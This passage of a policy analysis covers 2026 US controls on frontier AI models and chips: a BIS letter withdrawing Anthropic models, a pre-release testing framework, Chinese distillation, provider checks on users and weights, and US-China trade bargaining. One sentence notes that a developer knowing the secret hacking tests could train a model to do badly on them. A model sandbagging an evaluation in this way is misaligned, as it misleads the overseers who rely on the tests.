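The letter also required less internal review than a licence would have. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS did not have to consult them before sending an is-informed letter and had not done so. This procedure allows a quick response to an emergency, but it also lets a few officials withdraw a product worldwide without giving public reasons.

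### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on the release of advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

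The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. But Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer does not use the voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this.

That threat changes a developer's calculation even if BIS rarely carries it out. Suppose a 30-day wait before release costs $1 million a day, and losing a model after release costs $5 million a day because customers already depend on it. The wait costs $30 million, while an 18-day withdrawal like June's costs $90 million. The developer should then wait if it thinks releasing immediately carries more than a one-in-three chance of such a withdrawal. If government testing runs alongside work the developer would be doing anyway, the wait costs less, and a lower chance of withdrawal is enough to justify it.

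OpenAI accepted limits on the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic letter. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared the model for broad release by 8 July.

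The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Both object mainly to the procedure, and a published rule could address much of that objection.

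Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or the appeals process.

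### How customers abroad saw it

A foreign data centre can keep using its chips after Washington stops further sales, but Fable's foreign customers lost access to the model within a day. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect is therefore stronger for closed models than for chips, and a promise of lasting access to a closed model is harder to believe.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report three announcements that they call responses to American policy. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, promoting access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai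 must have begun training its model before the order.

They also conclude that users around the world lost trust that will be hard to repair. That is plausible, though they give no figures for customers who left Anthropic because of the order. Their best evidence is a broader shift to Chinese open-weight models that began before the order. Between late 2024 and 2026, these models rose from under 2% to a majority of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. National models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also build on Qwen. Price and the freedom to adapt the models explain part of this growth, and much of it happened before June.

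Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, a more immediate worry for their governments. The partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still discussing with the government whether to widen access for international partners. As written, the order also treated the British government's AI Security Institute like any other foreign user, although the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

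*Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* (Stanciuc, 2026) predicted that the government might reverse the directive but that the precedent would remain. Under Clayton and his co-authors' model, a customer that expects another cut-off has a reason to pay for an alternative, even a worse one. An alternative to an AI model can be cheap, since a company can download an open-weight model and keep it ready on its own servers.

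### Distillation

A company can also benefit from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at an illustrative $15 per million tokens, would cost $30,000. If the developer spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, each would ask 1,000 questions and spend $30, which looks like ordinary use.

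On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but these are contract terms, which are hard to enforce against a company in China.

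*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. The method is standard, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones. But the officials' defence does not address the complaint that Chinese companies took answers from a competitor that had forbidden it, perhaps through accounts that hid their identity.

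The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither claim is supported by a measurement, and each side benefits if its version is believed.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers can be very effective. In an experiment published in 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on answers from its much larger R1 model, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error solved 47%. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see R1's full reasoning, whereas American providers often hide their models' reasoning from users. The comparison is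 also weak evidence of how well a developer could train a model as large as the one it is copying, which would take far more computing power.

Other explanations for the narrowing gap are at least as well documented. One is the computing power available to Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk put at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips. Another, from Graylin and Rosenwasser, is that chip controls pushed Chinese developers to work more efficiently. A long interruption in access to American models might help separate these causes, but the 18-day interruption in June was far too short.

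Some American officials suggested in the summer that they would retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Such restrictions could discourage American companies from using those models, but they could not undo what a Chinese developer had already learned from an American one. An article on technological power in Just Security warns that limits on American open models would lead universities and governments that cannot afford closed models to build on Chinese open models instead.

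### What a provider would have to check

An order like June's requires a provider to know each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to determine it. An internet address shows only a connection's approximate location, which a user can disguise. A passport shows citizenship, but the EAR do not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. A French engineer in Boston with permanent residence could therefore use the model, while a French colleague on a short visit could not.

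Even a good check would let some foreign users through. Anthropic described the recalled model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a check wrongly passed 1% of 100 million foreign users, a million would still have access. The provider also often sells to businesses that build the model into their own products, and it may never learn who uses those products. Nvidia has the same difficulty identifying its customers' customers.

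A rule based on who owns the customer, like the November 2026 rule for rented chips, would be easier to follow because a provider has far fewer business customers than users, but it would not stop individuals who use false names. Even this kind of check is impractical for open-weight models. Another Just Security article argues that customer checks would destroy open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks, since anyone who passed them could share the model.

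In usage monitoring, the provider checks what people do with the model instead of who they are. Anthropic screens requests to Fable with classifiers and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. False alarms are hard to avoid because misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 1% of flagged requests will then be harmful. The provider can block all flagged requests and annoy its customers, or send them to human reviewers, who will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

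Providers and officials also have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others can find it. A published scale could have narrowed the argument in June. But all the companies drafting it have models to sell, so the government would need to test the scores itself.

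None of these checks matters once someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the provider's classifiers or customer records. Providers can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Text takes up so little space that a server sending 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 users transmits only about 200 kilobytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow this traffic, but copying a one-terabyte model through the same connection would take almost 12 days, giving the provider time to notice.

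The limit does not stop an employee who can copy the weights directly to a drive. The June order had a stronger legal basis here, because giving a foreign employee the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. But nationality is a crude way to choose whom to trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Many of them are probably citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, so it would have barred a smaller share. A provider would gain more security by letting very few employees of any nationality copy the weights, and by requiring two of them to approve each copy.

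## How China has responded

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule on rented chips, two Chinese ministries condemned it and one threatened countermeasures. A week later, China extended a concession on mineral exports that it could have let lapse. Chinese officials' statements about the controls often differ from their actions, and the actions are better evidence of how the controls affect bargaining.

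### Beijing's case against the controls

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused it of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying American law to people and companies abroad. Xi Jinping made a broader charge in March 2023, saying that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. On this view, the military argument for the controls is a pretext for keeping China behind.

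Washington's willingness to license the H20 in exchange for a share of the revenue has given this view some support. But the new allegations in *United States v. Liaw*, about servers ordered through a man whose company develops parts for Chinese missiles, suggest that the military concern is real.

The commerce ministry complained instead that the November rule departed from the "important consensus" between Xi and President Trump, and promised countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). None of the terms either government has published since 2025 rules out new chip controls. But Xi had told Trump in September that on AI the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs'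 *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The leaders' promise of "strategic stability" was vague enough that Chinese officials may have taken it to exclude new restrictions, while American officials evidently did not.

### Turning down American chips

In August 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, Chinese officials advised companies against buying the chip, especially for government work. They had raised concerns about hidden controls in the hardware, and remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, gave them a second reason. He had said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. They also wanted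 to avoid the dependence he described.

The guidance went further in September 2025, when China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November, according to Reuters, officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

The United States opened case-by-case licensing for the much stronger H200 in January 2026, and Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents the same week that the chip was not permitted. Beijing eased its position slightly in July. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and total purchases might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Chinese companies had asked for more than twice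 that number, Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.

The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put them because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland. However, it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. With servers and cooling, 200,000 H200s would need about 320 megawatts. In November CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong. Grunewald estimated that only about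 40,000 had entered the mainland under licence, a fifth of the ceiling reported in July.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). His account is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong, and it overlooks that Chinese companies wanted the chips but government officials rationed them.

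Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. A ration fits both aims, since it gives the leading AI companies some help without taking many customers away from Huawei. It also did China fairly little harm as long as those companies could rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate of rented capacity is equivalent to about a million H200s, five times the reported ceiling on purchases. The November rule threatens that capacity, so continued rationing will probably hurt China more than it has so far.

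### Chinese chipmakers gain ground

When Chinese officials turn away Nvidia chips, Chinese companies can compete for those sales. The government also supports its chipmakers directly, and in May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Some local governments have reportedly cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips, which tend to need more power for the same work.

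Estimates of how much of the market these companies have won differ. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied about 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in all of 2025, and Chinese makers about 41%, with Huawei accounting for roughly half of the Chinese makers' share. These figures could both be right, because Huang was describing new business in the autumn, after the guidance against the H20, while IDC's figure includes the months before April, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 without a licence. Huang also had a motive for stressing the loss, because he was arguing for looser controls.

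IDC counted cards rather than computing power, and an H20 is far slower at arithmetic than most data-centre chips. ChinaTalk's estimates, which include smuggled chips, imply that Chinese-made chips already supplied about half of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, measured by arithmetic speed. In July 2026, *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) reported that companies were moving still more of their spending to domestic suppliers.

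This policy predates the American controls. China created its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before BIS restricted AI chips. But Chinese technology companies preferred Nvidia's products and had little commercial reason to accept weaker ones until the controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. Chinese guidance then made buying from Nvidia politically awkward. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which may be true of their best chips, but a country can reduce its dependence considerably with chips that are good enough.

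### Rare earths

China refines around 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. Its government can therefore threaten to cut off supplies to car makers and arms manufacturers, much as Washington can with buyers of AI chips.

Chinese officials first restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, by requiring export licences for them in 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, they banned most exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during the tariff war, they extended licensing to seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of these materials.

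China announced its most ambitious controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on companies owned by listed firms. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export many products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of a product's value, such as $1,000 worth in a $1 million machine. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 25%. China also planned to review applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips.

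After years of objecting to long-arm jurisdiction, the application of one country's laws beyond its borders, Beijing wrote a rule that reached further than the American ones. This weakens its objection on principle, though it doesn't answer the complaint that American controls hold back Chinese industry. The rule also worked. Trump first threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce.

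### A truce renewed in short terms

The truce began in May 2025, when the United States suspended part of its new tariffs for 90 days (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, 2025). In August, Trump extended the suspension to 10 November.

The Busan deal was the first of these arrangements to cover export controls on both sides. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend its October controls and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and to lower tariffs by ten percentage points. The document does not mention AI chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed the chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some.

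The White House described the general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Six months later, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, it announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In September it was still working to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). American buyers thus have a problem similar to the one BIS has with chips, because an official in Beijing can slow down a licence without announcing anything, and the buyer cannot tell whether the delay is administrative or a form of pressure.

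The Beijing summit also created a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that excludes advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), argued that starting with easy goods, such as farm products, can build mutual trust. It may, but soybeans need no inspectors and have little military use, so a successful deal on them is weak evidence about whether a deal on chips would hold.

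| Agreement | What it covered | How long it was to last | Published terms on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Tariffs | 90 days | None |
| Extension, August 2025 | Tariffs | To 10 November 2025 | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | Tariffs, rare earths, the Affiliates Rule | One year | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Boards of trade and investment, purchases | No fixed term | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel, extension of the truce | Truce to 10 January 2027 | None in China's list |

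### The September channel for AI incidents

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards China published a list of eight results, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. The two governments would hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list does not define an incident or oblige either government to report one.

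Such a channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country disrupted a bank in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from treating an accident as an attack. The channel also requires very little of two governments that distrust each other, because each decides for itself what to disclose. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict that rivals reach this kind of agreement more easily than one that needs inspectors.

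The two governments' accounts of the summit differ. China's list mentions neither chips nor rare earths, although the White House mentioned rare earths. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's list, published the same day, calls it AI throughout. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

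In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry "resolutely" opposed the order (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The US rule on rented chips followed on 16 November.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the talks, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

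The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship. EconoTimes reported in *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology should not carry out major military actions by itself. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but he does not mention the armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language readout doesn't mention them either. That readout quotes Trump as proposing more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", while Xi uses the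 ordinary Chinese term for AI.

Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a wider understanding is plausible. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Only the American side has described the commitment, so China could also deny having made it.

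Neither Chinese readout mentions chips or export controls, although the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Xi's call for the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade could include chips. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, after Trump took a "very firm line". He did not say whether Trump had taken that line with Xi or with his own officials. Chips probably came up in some form, but neither leader announced a concession.

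On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remained in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

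China's extension of the minerals suspension may have been less generous than it looks. In September the two sides had extended the wider truce by two months, from 10 November to 10 January, and China extended the suspension by the same two months, so it was probably doing what it had already promised. Still, the November rule gave China an excuse to break that promise, and China didn't use it.

### Leverage or distrust

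Observers of these negotiations disagree about whether controls make agreement more likely. Some think they do, because they give Washington something to trade. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after Shenzhen that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", which suggests that China might offer something in return. Others think controls push China towards self-reliance and make American promises less believable. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said that the summit would not change Washington's basic choice to compete and that China should not have "excessive illusions".

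| Event | Does leverage explain it? | Does distrust explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: chip-design software for rare earth magnets | Yes | No |
| 2025–2026: China turns down most H20s and H200s | Only in part | Yes |
| October 2025: the Busan truce | Yes, but both sides had leverage | Only its short term |
| September 2026: the AI incident channel | No | Only its modest terms |
| November 2026: China keeps its minerals concession | Yes | No |

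In July 2025 the United States lifted a control on software in exchange for Chinese magnets. This is the best evidence that export controls give leverage, but the United States only regained access it had lost a few months earlier, when China restricted the magnets. The Busan truce was similar, since each side suspended a rule less than six weeks old. Such threats can cancel each other out without bringing the two governments any closer to an agreement on AI.

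China's refusal to buy H200s is the strongest evidence against the view that chip sales give the United States leverage. A government that turns the chips away has little to fear from a threat to stop selling them. China may have complained about the H20 to get better chips, as the Congressional Research Service suggested, and Trump did offer the H200 four months after the guidance against the H20. But if that had been China's only aim, Beijing would have let the H200s in. It may be holding out for even better chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, but it has turned down a large amount of computing power while it waits.

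The events of November 2026 are harder to explain by distrust. A rule issued three days before a summit neither spoiled the meeting nor ended the minerals concession, as it should have if new controls destroyed China's willingness to bargain. Chinese leaders seem to have blamed only part of the American government. Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing attributed the new rule to divisions inside the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump. That is a weak basis for a lasting agreement, because Trump cannot promise what Congress will do. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to press for stricter chip controls.

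Tariffs complicate the comparison because they rose and fell at the same time as the export controls. The period from October 2022 to January 2025 is a cleaner test, since chip controls tightened repeatedly while tariffs changed much less. China responded by restricting mineral exports and giving its chipmakers more money. The two governments held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued the statement on nuclear weapons, but they made no deal on chips. This favours the distrust reading, but the Biden administration said it would not trade its security controls for anything, so the controls could not have served as leverage for an agreement.

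The two effects also work at different speeds. A new control can lead to negotiations within weeks, while a Chinese substitute takes years to build. As the model by Clayton and his co-authors implies, every improvement in Huawei's chips reduces what Washington can demand, and the controls give Huawei more customers. Washington therefore has a reason to trade its leverage for something lasting before it loses that leverage. So far it has obtained mainly minerals, farm purchases and short extensions.

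The next few months should help show which of the two readings is right. The truce expires on 10 January, the minerals suspension on 27 January, and the grace period for data centres with large Chinese tenants on 17 February. As rented computing power becomes scarcer, Chinese AI companies will increasingly want the H200s in Hong Kong. If Beijing lets the chips in and offers something in return for a steadier supply, the leverage reading will have its first clear example involving AI chips. If Beijing keeps rationing them and tells companies to make do with Huawei's chips, American chips will have lost much of their value as a bargaining tool, even though Chinese companies still want them.
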